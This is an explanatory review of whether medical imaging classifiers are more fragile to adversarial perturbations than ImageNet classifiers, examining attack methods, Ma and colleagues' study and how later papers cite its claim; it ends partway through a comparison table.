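# Are medical imaging classifiers unusually fragile to adversarial perturbations?

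## What makes an image classifier fragile, and how is fragility measured?

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the assignment from labelled examples. Researchers have trained such networks to recognise diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in X-rays and melanoma in magnified pictures of skin, in some cases about as accurately as specialists.

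These networks have a weakness that ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal. Someone with access to a network can compute a small change to an image, often too faint for a person to see, that makes the network give a wrong answer. Researchers call this change an adversarial perturbation. Networks that classify everyday photographs, which the literature calls natural images, have the same weakness. Since 2019, however, many papers have repeated the claim that smaller perturbations are enough to cause wrong answers in networks trained on medical images than in those trained on natural images.

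### The size of a perturbation

Most studies in this dispute measure a perturbation by the largest change it makes to any single pixel, called the L∞ distance. The perturbation budget, ε, limits this change. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that an attacker may change every pixel by up to that limit. They also concede that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

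An ordinary digital image stores each pixel as one of 256 grey levels, numbered 0 to 255 (a colour image has three such numbers per pixel). Networks usually take rescaled values. On a scale from 0 to 1, one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039, and a budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight levels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a sensible classifier should ignore changes smaller than 1/255, because the file format discards them. Attack studies sometimes use budgets smaller than one grey level. These attacks work on the numbers in memory, because a network accepts any real number as a pixel value, but saving the result as an 8-bit file would round each change to zero or to a full level.

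Papers that use different pixel scales can report different ε values for the same perturbation. Some networks take pixel values from −1 to 1, where one grey level is 2/255, or about 0.0078. Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known demonstration, on an ImageNet classifier called GoogLeNet, used an ε of 0.007, which they explain was the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. A reader who assumed a 0-to-1 scale would mistake it for nearly two grey levels.

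### How an attack works

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target network and can compute its gradients, the rates at which its output changes as each pixel changes. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one network and uses it against another, which often works, though less reliably. Either attack can be untargeted, where any wrong answer counts as success, or targeted, where the network must give a particular wrong answer chosen beforehand.

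Comparisons of fragility depend a good deal on whether the attacks are targeted or untargeted. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as, in effect, running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result. An untargeted attack therefore never needs a larger perturbation than a targeted one, and on a task with a thousand classes it may need a far smaller one than an attack on a randomly chosen target. With two classes, such as melanoma and benign, the two kinds of attack are the same because there is only one wrong answer.

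The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It uses the loss L, a number that training tries to reduce and that is high when the network gives the correct class y a low probability. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image x, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

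x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ]

Here Π stands for projection, which takes any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit after each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from as many as 100,000 random starting points around the same image and found that the final losses were similar. They took this as evidence that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, and PGD became the standard test. They also trained networks on images attacked with PGD, a defence known as adversarial training. The claim about medical classifiers concerns models that had ordinary training, with no defence added.

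Two other attacks are also common. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses optimisation to search for a small perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. A common L∞ version takes PGD steps that shrink the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. AutoAttack, from *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), runs four attacks in a fixed configuration: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, another white-box attack, and one that needs no gradients. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank defended models (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022).

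Fragility is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after an attack with a stated perturbation budget. A successful attack proves that a perturbation within that budget can fool the network, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none can, so a weak attack can make the network look more robust than it is. When Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 published models, they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for nearly all of them, and the drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models.

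One cause they identify is gradient masking, where a model looks robust because the attack's gradients are uninformative. If a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the usual loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. In a model trained on small natural images, they showed that dividing all the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the network's answers, restored the gradients and made the attack far more effective. This also matters for undefended medical models, because a very confident network can be harder to fool with a careless attack without being any more robust.

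### Margin, gradient and the flipping threshold

Robust accuracy depends on the budget the experimenter picks. A more direct measure for a single image is its flipping threshold, the smallest ε at which an attack changes the classifier's answer. If the network behaves linearly near the image, two quantities determine the threshold.

A classifier computes one score per class and answers with the class that has the highest score. Let m be the margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the strongest rival's. Let g be the gradient of that gap, with one entry gᵢ for each pixel value. If the network is locally linear, changing pixel value i by δᵢ changes the margin by gᵢδᵢ, and the total change is the sum over all pixel values. An attacker with budget ε reduces the margin fastest by moving every value the full distance ε against the sign of its gradient. Each value then removes ε|gᵢ|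 from the margin, and together they remove

ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε · ‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁, the L1 norm, is just the name for that sum of absolute values. The answer flips when the amount removed equals the margin, so the flipping threshold is

ε* = m / ‖g‖₁

*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) derives this result in a general form that also covers other ways of measuring distance. With more than two classes, one computes the ratio for each rival class and takes the smallest, which does not always belong to the class with the second-highest score.

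If the margin is 2 and the gradient norm is 400, the threshold is 2/400 = 0.005. On a 0-to-1 scale, that is about 1.3/255, a little over one grey level. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 values, so a norm of 400 means an average gradient of less than 0.003 per value. Moving one value by 0.005 shifts the margin by about 0.00001. The attack works because all 150,528 shifts reduce the margin. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and, if the gradients were all about equally large, would typically shift the margin by only about 0.005.

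A model can therefore be fragile on an image because its margin is small or because its gradient is large:

| Margin | Gradient norm | Flipping threshold | In grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 0.005 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 400 | 0.0025 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 800 | 0.0025 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 0.005 | 1.3 |

The network in the last row has scores ten times as large as those of the network in the first row. Its margin and gradient are also ten times as large, so its threshold is exactly the same. A steep gradient therefore doesn't prove that a network is fragile unless one also knows the margin.

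The linear formula is only an approximation, because networks are not linear. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, tested a related prediction, that an attack with budget ε raises the loss by about ε times the L1 norm of the loss gradient. The prediction closely matched the damage in their experiments. *Neural Expansion* (2026) gives a version of the threshold formula for movement in a single direction, with an explicit error term. The more the network curves between the image and the point where its answer changes, the weaker the simple ratio's guarantee. FGSM and PGD would do equally well if networks were exactly linear. PGD does better because it recomputes the gradient as it changes. The attack *DeepFool* (2015) estimates the threshold itself in a similar way, by repeatedly replacing the network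 with a linear approximation and moving the image accordingly.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also proved that, for many standard architectures before training, the L1 norm of the gradient grows with the square root of the number of input values. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of values, and so about doubles the gradient norm. Their experiments showed the same dependence after training, although stronger regularisation (penalties that keep a network's gradients small) weakened it. Comparing a network that takes large medical images with one that takes small natural images would therefore partly measure the effect of resolution.

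### How researchers build medical classifiers

Medical classifiers usually start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of natural images in 1,000 classes. The developer replaces the final layer, which produces the 1,000 scores, with one that has an output for each diagnosis, then continues training on medical images. This second stage is called fine-tuning. Medical datasets are small because expert labels are expensive, and pretraining partly makes up for the lack of data. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) observed that nearly all of the most successful published methods in medical computer vision were built by fine-tuning one of a small set of ImageNet networks. Most of the robustness studies reviewed in Apostolidis and Papakostas's *A Survey on Adversarial Deep Learning Robustness in Medical Image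 Analysis* (2021) also used pretrained networks, often from the ResNet family for classification.

The number of classes is also typically small. The public dataset most used for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, grades the disease on five levels, but researchers often merge these into two, according to whether the case needs referral to a specialist. In the threshold formula, having few classes should if anything make a classifier less fragile, because the attacker has fewer rival classes to choose from. But the formula doesn't show how training on a narrow task affects the margin and the gradient, which much of the later argument is about.

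"Medical images" covers material that looks very different:

- Fundus photographs are colour pictures of the retina, taken through the pupil.
- Chest X-rays are grey-scale projections of the whole chest.
- Dermoscopy produces magnified colour pictures of skin lesions.
- Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to image the layers of the retina in cross-section.
- Computed tomography (CT) assembles cross-sections of the body from many X-ray measurements.
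- Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produces cross-sections using magnetic fields and radio waves.
- Pathology images show stained tissue under a microscope.

Attack studies have not covered all types of medical images evenly. Apostolidis and Papakostas found that MRI, X-ray and dermoscopy were the most studied, CT and fundus images were also common, and only one paper had tested histopathology and microscopy images. General claims about medical images from those years are therefore based on only a few types.

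### The first attacks on medical models

In April 2018, Finlayson and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, for three yes-or-no tasks: detecting diabetic retinopathy in fundus photographs, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays and melanoma in dermoscopy images. Accuracy on clean images was 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6%. A 20-step white-box PGD attack reduced it to 0% on all three tasks, and the networks gave their wrong answers with an average confidence of 100%. The team also tested the classifiers on perturbations computed on a separately trained network of the same architecture. Under this attack, accuracy was 0.01% on fundus images, 15.1% on chest X-rays and 37.9% on dermoscopy images.

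The budget was 0.02, which is about five grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and about two and a half if they run from −1 to 1. Since the white-box attack succeeded on every image, every flipping threshold was below the budget, but testing only one budget doesn't show how far below.

Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, published the same month, used only transferred attacks and found much milder effects. They fine-tuned three ImageNet networks on half of a library of 1,300 dermoscopy images in ten classes and tested them on the other half. Averaged over three types of attack, accuracy fell by between about 7 and 25 percentage points, depending on the network. The effect also varied widely by attack. FGSM reduced the accuracy of MobileNet, a small network, from 80% to between 21% and 34%, whereas DeepFool and a third attack, which changes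 selected pixels, left it at 66% or above. DeepFool probably had less effect because it stops as soon as the first network's answer changes, and a perturbation that only just fools one network is less likely to fool another.

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, give a different figure for Paschali and colleagues' paper: a fall from above 87% to almost 0%, which matches Finlayson and colleagues' white-box result instead.

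Later in 2018, Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh's *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* tested ten attacks on two large networks trained to separate diseased from healthy chests. These networks were not pretrained on ImageNet, so networks can evidently be fooled without it. Gradient-based white-box attacks reduced accuracy from between 70% and 73% to 1% or less, while the same kinds of attack, when transferred, left it between 43% and 59%. A single-pixel attack never worked. The test set had only 200 images, and the networks misclassified more than a quarter of them before any attack. The attacks searched for the smallest perturbation that would work, which is close to measuring the flipping threshold, but the published tables give only accuracy, not the perturbation sizes.

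The three studies show that medical models can be fooled, which is hardly in doubt when the attacker has white-box access. By 2018, natural-image models were well known to have the same weakness. None of the studies attacked a natural-image classifier alongside the medical ones, so none could show that medical models are fooled more easily. Finlayson and colleagues wrote that "medicine may be uniquely susceptible to adversarial attacks", but they did not argue that medical models can be fooled with smaller perturbations than natural-image models. Their reasons were the money at stake in healthcare, doctors' disagreement about the true diagnosis, the standardised way of taking the images, and the small number of network designs in use.

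That argument came from Ma and colleagues, who compared the budgets needed to attack medical and natural-image classifiers and concluded that the medical ones can be more vulnerable. Apostolidis and Papakostas repeated the conclusion in 2021, and Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, wrote that several works had shown attacks to be more severe on medical images than on natural ones. In terms of the formula, the claim is that m / ‖g‖₁ is typically lower for an undefended medical model than for a comparable natural-image model. Testing it requires using the same attack, goal, pixel scale and image size for both models, with budgets small enough that the attack fails on some images of each type.

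## What did the study behind the claim do and find?

Ma and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in 2019, and *Pattern Recognition* published it in 2021. They asked whether attackers can fool medical classifiers as easily as natural-image classifiers, and what causes any difference. The journal version adds an experiment and drops one of the first version's three explanations.

### The networks and the attacks

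The study used the same three yes-or-no tasks as Finlayson and colleagues and followed their procedure for collecting the images. The tasks were to detect diabetic retinopathy in fundus photographs (75,397 training and 10,644 test images), pneumothorax in chest X-rays (53,219 and 8,383), and melanoma in dermoscopy images (18,438 and only 533).

All three networks were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. Ma and colleagues replaced the final layer with a 128-unit layer followed by two outputs, then trained each network for 200 passes through its data. They cropped the images to 224 by 224 pixels and varied them with random rotations, shifts and flips. They added no defence against adversarial perturbations.

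The study used four white-box attacks: FGSM, PGD, the L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. BIM took 40 steps of ε/40, just enough to reach the perturbation limit, ε. PGD and CW took 20 steps of ε/10, so they could reach the limit and keep searching along it.

The attacks in the first version were targeted, always at the opposite class. With two classes, targeting doesn't change what counts as success, but it does affect how well the attack works on a confident network. Let m be the margin and p the probability that the network gives the correct class. A targeted attack lowers the loss for the wrong class, log(1 + eᵐ), whose gradient is p · ∇m. When the network is confident, p is close to 1, so the gradient is close to ∇m. The usual untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct class, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), whose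 gradient is −(1 − p) · ∇m and approaches zero as p approaches 1. So the form of gradient masking that Croce and Hein traced to overconfidence should not have weakened these attacks.

The perturbation budgets ranged from 0.2/255 to 5/255. The networks took pixel values from −1 to 1, so if the budgets apply to those values, 1/255 is half a grey level.

Ma and colleagues measured difficulty by the smallest perturbation budget at which most attacks succeed, for example more than 99%. That budget is roughly the 99th percentile of the images' flipping thresholds, so it depends on the most resistant images in the test set, and a typical image's threshold must be lower.

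### Results at a budget of 1/255

The table gives accuracy in per cent, from the first version.

| Attack | Fundus | Chest X-ray | Dermoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.03 | 94.89 | 87.62 |
| FGSM | 1.15 | 18.68 | 29.98 |
| BIM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| PGD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| CW | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.21 |

The attack rows appear to count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. On dermoscopy, it got 467 of the 533 test images right, and 0.43% is 2 out of 467 (2 out of 533 would be 0.38%). The gap between PGD and the other two strong attacks is therefore one image.

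The results are convincing as a measurement of medical models, because three different iterative attacks succeeded almost every time on three types of image. Finlayson and colleagues had already reduced accuracy to zero on the same tasks, but they allowed perturbations of up to 0.02, about five times as large if both papers used the same pixel scale.

FGSM was a much weaker attack than PGD on two of the three tasks. It left 140 of the 467 dermoscopy images correctly classified, while PGD left two. Both attacks would do equally well on a linear network, so the gradient near those images must change considerably within a budget of 1/255. A flipping threshold calculated from the gradient at the original image would therefore be wrong for many of them.

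Ma and colleagues concluded from these results that attacking medical images is "much easier" than attacking natural ones. They said natural images often need perturbations larger than 8/255, a figure they took from other papers.

The accepted version adds chest X-ray networks with three and four classes, attacked with a budget of 0.3/255. Accuracy under attack fell as classes were added, but so did accuracy on clean images. A network with a harder task usually has smaller margins, which alone make it easier to fool, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of classes from that of the harder task. It does show that medical networks with more than two classes can be attacked with budgets well below one grey level.

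### What the chest X-ray network had learned

Ma and colleagues also report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is normally the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing scores 50% and a perfect classifier scores 100%. In the accepted version of the paper, the chest X-ray network has about 94% accuracy on clean images but an AUC of only 61%. In the first version, its accuracy is 94.89% and its AUC is 73.87%.

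High accuracy with a low AUC usually points to class imbalance. *Automatic Diagnosis of Pneumothorax from Chest Radiographs* (2020) counts 5,298 images labelled pneumothorax among the 112,120 in the full public collection. Many of the others show different diseases, which a two-class task leaves out. *A Hybrid VDV Model for Automatic Diagnosis of Pneumothorax* (2020) describes a 5% sample with 271 pneumothorax images and 3,044 with no finding. A program that always answered "no finding" would be right on about 92% of these, so an accuracy of 94% is barely better.

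Finlayson and colleagues' paper and the first version of Ma and colleagues' paper report the same clean accuracies to one decimal place, but Finlayson and colleagues' AUCs are far higher: 0.910, 0.937 and 0.858, against 0.819, 0.739 and 0.787. Ma and colleagues may have computed the AUC from the networks' yes-or-no predictions instead of their scores. The AUC would then be the average of the share of diseased images and the share of healthy images that the network classifies correctly.

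The dermoscopy figures fit this explanation almost exactly. Suppose the test set had 135 melanomas and 398 benign lesions, and the network correctly identified 82 of the melanomas and 385 of the benign lesions.

- The accuracy is then 467/533, or 87.62%, and the average of the two shares is 78.74%. Both match the published values.
- If 5 of the 82 melanomas and 135 of the 385 benign lesions survived FGSM, the accuracy is 29.98% and the average is 20.58%. Both match again.
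- One surviving image of each kind reproduces both PGD figures, and one surviving benign image reproduces both figures for BIM and for CW.

These counts are reconstructed because the paper doesn't list them, but so many figures agree to the second decimal that coincidence seems unlikely.

The same method applied to the first version's chest X-ray figures gives about 700 pneumothorax images in a test set of 8,383. The network recognised about 340 of them, a little under half, and 99% of the healthy chests. For the accepted version, an AUC of 61.25% computed in this way means that the shares of pneumothorax cases and healthy chests recognised correctly add up to 122.5%. The healthy share can't be above 100%, and with 94% overall accuracy and so few diseased images, it can't be much below 93%. So the network recognised between 22% and 30% of the pneumothorax cases.

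That would make it a poor diagnostic tool, but the network could still have learned something about pneumothorax. Finlayson and colleagues' network had the same accuracy as the one in the first version and ranked the images well, with an AUC of 0.937. A network trained mostly on healthy chests can give diseased ones higher scores and still leave most of them below the 50% threshold for a "pneumothorax" label. The low AUC in Ma and colleagues' paper is good evidence that their network's decisions were lopsided, but weaker evidence about what it had learned.

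Class imbalance may also have made the rarer class easier to attack. If a network favours "healthy", it may classify the diseased images it recognises by only a small margin. In the reconstruction, FGSM flipped all of the roughly 340 recognised pneumothorax images, while about a fifth of the healthy ones kept their correct label. On dermoscopy, about 6% of the recognised melanomas kept theirs, compared with 35% of the benign lesions. Imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because PGD also flipped all the healthy chest images. But ImageNet's classes are much closer to equal in size, so imbalance is another difference that could affect a comparison between medical and ImageNet models. Ma and colleagues don't include it in their list of explanations.

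### The explanations Ma and colleagues gave

One of the three explanations for the difference in the first version is that medical tasks have few classes, which makes a targeted attack easier. Turning a cat into a plane, for example, may be harder than turning a healthy retina into a diseased one. This explanation holds only if the attack on natural images is also targeted. The conclusion of the accepted version no longer mentions the classification task and attributes the difference to the images and the networks, which fits the results for three and four classes.

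The second explanation is that the complex biological textures of some medical images "may lead to more vulnerable regions", where a small change in the pixels has a large effect on the loss. Ma and colleagues support this with saliency maps for a few example images. They in effect concede that the explanation is only partial, since they add that some natural images have complex textures too.

They rank the third explanation as the most important. Networks designed for large natural-image tasks "can be overparameterized for medical imaging tasks", and this results in a sharp loss landscape and so in high vulnerability. The argument has several steps:

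1. At an intermediate layer of ResNet-50, the patterns that the network extracts from medical images look simpler than those it extracts from natural images.
2. Learning simple patterns doesn't require a complex network, so ResNet-50 is larger than the task needs.
3. An over-complex network on a simple task usually produces a sharp loss, meaning one that rises steeply when the image changes slightly.
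4. A steep rise lets small perturbations change the answer.

Ma and colleagues support the first step with pictures and the sharpness in the third with plots of the loss around example images. For the link between the two, that the size of the network causes the sharpness, they only cite earlier work. All three medical networks were ResNet-50s, so the study didn't test whether a smaller network would be less fragile.

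Their wording is more cautious in some places than in others. In the abstract they write that medical models "can be more vulnerable", and in summarizing their explanations they use "may be due to". But in the first version they describe the higher vulnerability as "largely caused by" overparameterized networks, and in its discussion they tell other researchers, without qualification, that these networks "are more vulnerable to adversarial attacks". A later author could quote either the cautious or the confident wording and be faithful to the paper.

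Ma and colleagues also found that the perturbed medical images were easy to detect, but this has no bearing on how small a perturbation can be.

### How later papers repeated the claim

Wasserman (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks*, wrote that medical models "were, in fact, more vulnerable" than natural-image ones. Wasserman trained ResNet-50s on the same kinds of image and attacked them with PGD. The results are hard to reconcile with Ma and colleagues'. The skin-lesion network was fragile, losing 24% of its accuracy at a budget of 0.00125 and all of it at 0.01. It took a budget of at least 0.01 to reduce the retinopathy network's accuracy by 3%. On chest X-rays, accuracy was still 80.5% at a budget of 0.32, which lets the attack change each pixel by about a third of the full range if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

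The chest X-ray figure is not credible evidence of robustness. An undefended network that keeps its accuracy under a perturbation that large probably either gives the attack useless gradients or gives nearly every image the same answer. The retinopathy result is less extreme but open to the same doubt. Wasserman compared networks with and without an attention block, a component that weights some regions of the image more heavily, and did not examine why the three datasets differed so much. These numbers don't refute Ma and colleagues, but they show how much the measured fragility of a ResNet-50 on the same task can change with the training and the attack.

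By 2025, papers on other subjects were citing the comparison as background. Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, reports that Ma and colleagues found medical images "significantly more vulnerable". Liu drops the "can be" from the main claim but keeps the hedges in the explanations: complex features "could create" sensitive regions, and the network "may be overparameterized". Liu's own attacks altered the answers to a health questionnaire used to predict whether a person would die within four years, so their success rates of 33% to 65% are not evidence about images.

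Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, go further and write that Ma and colleagues "demonstrated" the greater susceptibility of medical images. They developed an attack that perturbs only the diseased area and tested it on skin lesions and fundus photographs. Their experiments didn't include a natural-image classifier, so they can't confirm the comparison either.

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review from April 2026, makes the same claim but cites different evidence. It states as fact that medical systems have "substantially lower algorithmic stability" than models trained on natural images, citing an earlier result in which a perturbation of 0.004, about 1/255, reduced accuracy to 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammography and 6.4% on MRI. All three figures come from medical models, so they can't show that natural-image models do better. They are also higher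 than the near-zero accuracies that Ma and colleagues measured with perturbations of almost the same size, though the networks and attacks may not be comparable.

Some papers keep the hedge. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a 2026 paper on diagnosing malaria from microscope images, says that medical images "might be even more susceptible". It credits Dong and colleagues' survey, but the reasons it gives are now that medical images are highly standardised and that their foregrounds and backgrounds overlap, rather than network size or a sharp loss. It then cites another study as corroboration, on the grounds that labelled medical images are scarce and their backgrounds very similar. These citations are not separate confirmations that medical images are more susceptible, because they offer different proposed causes for the difference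 without measuring it.

Other recent papers claim only what the attack results directly support. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) says that attacks on medical images often require "only minimal perturbations", without comparing them to natural images. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of how well attacks transfer between medical models, cites Ma and colleagues for the point that small perturbations cause errors, and also leaves out the comparison.

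## Do ordinary ImageNet classifiers need larger perturbations?

Ma and colleagues compared medical images with natural ones but measured only the medical side. Their attacks nearly always fooled the medical networks at a budget of 1/255, and they counted any wrong answer as success. For natural images, such as those in ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a collection of very small pictures in ten classes), they wrote that targeted attacks often need more than 8/255 "to generally succeed", and cited a plot in an older paper.

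### The plot behind the 8/255 figure

The plot comes from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which mainly studies whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. The paper uses the plot to compare three attacks before turning to photographs. The plot shows the accuracy of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with ordinary training, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, at budgets from 2/255 to 128/255. Because it has no point below 2/255, it can't show whether attacks succeed at 1/255.

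Two of the three attacks, FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), succeed if the network outputs any wrong class. The third is targeted and pushes each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Kurakin and colleagues chose this target because it leads to more interesting mistakes, such as a sled dog classified as an airplane instead of as another breed of sled dog. Ma and colleagues must have had this third attack in mind, and its target is close to the hardest of the 999 wrong classes.

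The plot shows how often the network still gave the correct class, not how often the attack reached that target, so any wrong class counted as fooling the network.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), a companion paper by the same three authors, gives exact figures for this attack. Inception v3 classified 78.3% of clean images correctly. Under the least-likely-class attack, its accuracy fell to 23.3% at a budget of 2/255, 5.5% at 4/255, 1.8% at 8/255 and 0.7% at 16/255. If the images it still classified correctly under attack were all ones it had classified correctly when clean, the attack fooled 97.7% of the initially correct images at 8/255 and 99.1% at 16/255. Ma and colleagues' standard was that more than 99% of attacks succeed, so "more than 8/255" is a fair reading of the curve by that standard. But on the same assumption, the attack had already fooled about 70% of those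 images at 2/255 and 93% at 4/255.

The attack was also crude. Each step moved a pixel by one whole grey level, and the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, where ε is the perturbation budget in grey levels. That gives two or three steps at a budget of 2 and ten steps at a budget of 8. Kurakin and colleagues say they chose this number heuristically, to reach the edge of the budget with a manageable amount of computation.

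Untargeted BIM left 31.4% of images correctly classified at 2/255 and still left 25.9% at 16/255. An untargeted attack should never need a larger budget than a targeted one, so something was wrong with the attack. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest scores, was 28.8% at 16/255, only 2.9 points above the ordinary accuracy. So on almost every image, BIM either pushed the correct class out of the top five or left it in first place. Gradient masking on the images where the network was most confident would produce this pattern and is a likely explanation, but Kurakin and colleagues did not investigate it.

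### The same network under a stronger attack

In the same year, Carlini and Wagner also attacked Inception v3, using 1,000 images that it classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that worked, rather than fixing a budget. The table gives their average L∞ distances, converted to grey levels. For attacks that sometimes failed, the average covers only the successes.

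| Attack | Any wrong answer | Average target | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Iterative FGSM | 1.0 | 2.6 (99% success) | 7.7 (98% success) |
| FGSM | 1.0 | 16.3 (2% success) | Never succeeded |

The older iterative attack needed an average perturbation of 7.7 grey levels when aimed at the least likely class, close to the 8/255 that Ma and colleagues quote. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed 2.6 for the same target. When any wrong class counted as success, both attacks needed an average of 1.0. The choice of attack and goal therefore changes the required perturbation almost eightfold on a single network, even without medical images.

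Even 1.0 may be too high, because Carlini and Wagner rounded their attacked images to whole grey levels before counting a success. Two different 8-bit images always differ by at least one level, or 0.0039 on a 0-to-1 scale. Carlini and Wagner reported 0.004 for three attacks of very different strength, which suggests that all three had reached the smallest distance the method could record.

If the printed distances also describe the rounded images, at most about 15% of the images needed a perturbation of two or more grey levels. This is because an average that rounds to 0.004 is below 0.0045, or 1.15 grey levels, and no rounded image can change by less than one level. At least about 85% therefore changed class with a perturbation of one grey level, and some might have needed only a fraction of a level before rounding.

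Carlini and Wagner also wrote that they could give an ImageNet image any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes it by one grey level. This is an overstatement, because their averages for chosen targets were 1.5 and 2.6 levels. One level is close to what they measured for untargeted attacks.

Their results for CIFAR-10 don't support the 8/255 figure either. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed 2.3 grey levels on average for the easiest target and 4.8 for the hardest.

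### Later measurements

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets its leaderboard's L∞ budget at the familiar 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and at 4/255 for ImageNet. These values come from earlier work, which chose them to keep an image's true label unchanged, regardless of how large a perturbation an ordinary network can withstand. The budgets are meant for testing defended networks. An undefended network in the CIFAR-10 table classified 94.78% of clean images correctly and 0.0% of images attacked at 8/255.

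Robust accuracies on the ImageNet leaderboard can mislead in the same way. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports robust accuracies of 26% to 64% at 4/255, but these are for models built to resist attack. Where the study could match a robust model with an undefended one of the same architecture, the robust model was 8.5 to 20 points less accurate on clean images. Comparing an undefended medical network with these robust models would mostly measure the effect of the defence.

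*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of undefended ImageNet models, covering 326 networks, a few of which were adversarially trained. Its main score combines accuracy under FGSM and ten-step PGD, both at 8/255, and divides the result by clean accuracy. The average score was 0.2, as if a fifth of the correctly classified images stayed correct after a perturbation of eight grey levels. Under AutoAttack, the average was 0.04, and nearly all the networks without adversarial training fell below 10% accuracy. Hesse and colleagues kept the weaker attacks because AutoAttack's success rate was "excessively high" for their benchmark.

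Results at smaller budgets are scarcer. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) reports that ten-step PGD reduced an undefended ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, to below 10% accuracy at the smallest budget tested. That budget was 1% of the image's largest pixel value, or at most 2.6 grey levels if values ran from 0 to 255. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) used a budget of one grey level to compare undefended ResNets with vision transformers, a newer network design. ResNets held up better under FGSM and transformers under PGD, at least among models with a medium amount of training data. A one-level budget can only separate models in this way if it causes errors on a good share of the images.

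Figures for CIFAR-10 are much lower. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that the smallest successful BIM perturbation for an undefended ResNet-50 had a median of 0.001 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about a quarter of a grey level. Because that figure has only one significant digit, the median could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.38 levels. DeepFool's median was 0.0001, or about a fortieth of a level. At 8/255, accuracy was 0% under BIM but 34.6% under the one-step FGSM, so a one-step attack would again have made the network look far more robust than it is.

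The CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and Wagner attacked needed perturbations of 2.3 levels on average, about nine times the BIM figure. This ratio is rough because it compares a mean with a median, and the networks and attacks also differ. Still, two undefended classifiers of the same natural images can differ by about as much as the gap Ma and colleagues claim between medical and natural image classifiers.

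### The two halves side by side

The medical figures in the next table come from the accepted version of Ma and colleagues' paper. The one-level estimate for Inception v3 follows from Carlini and Wagner's average, and the other Inception v3 figures come from Kurakin and colleagues.

| Network | Attack | Goal | Budget in grey levels | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three medical ResNet-50s | PGD, 20 steps | Any wrong answer (2 classes) | 1, or 0.5 | 0.0% to 0.4% |
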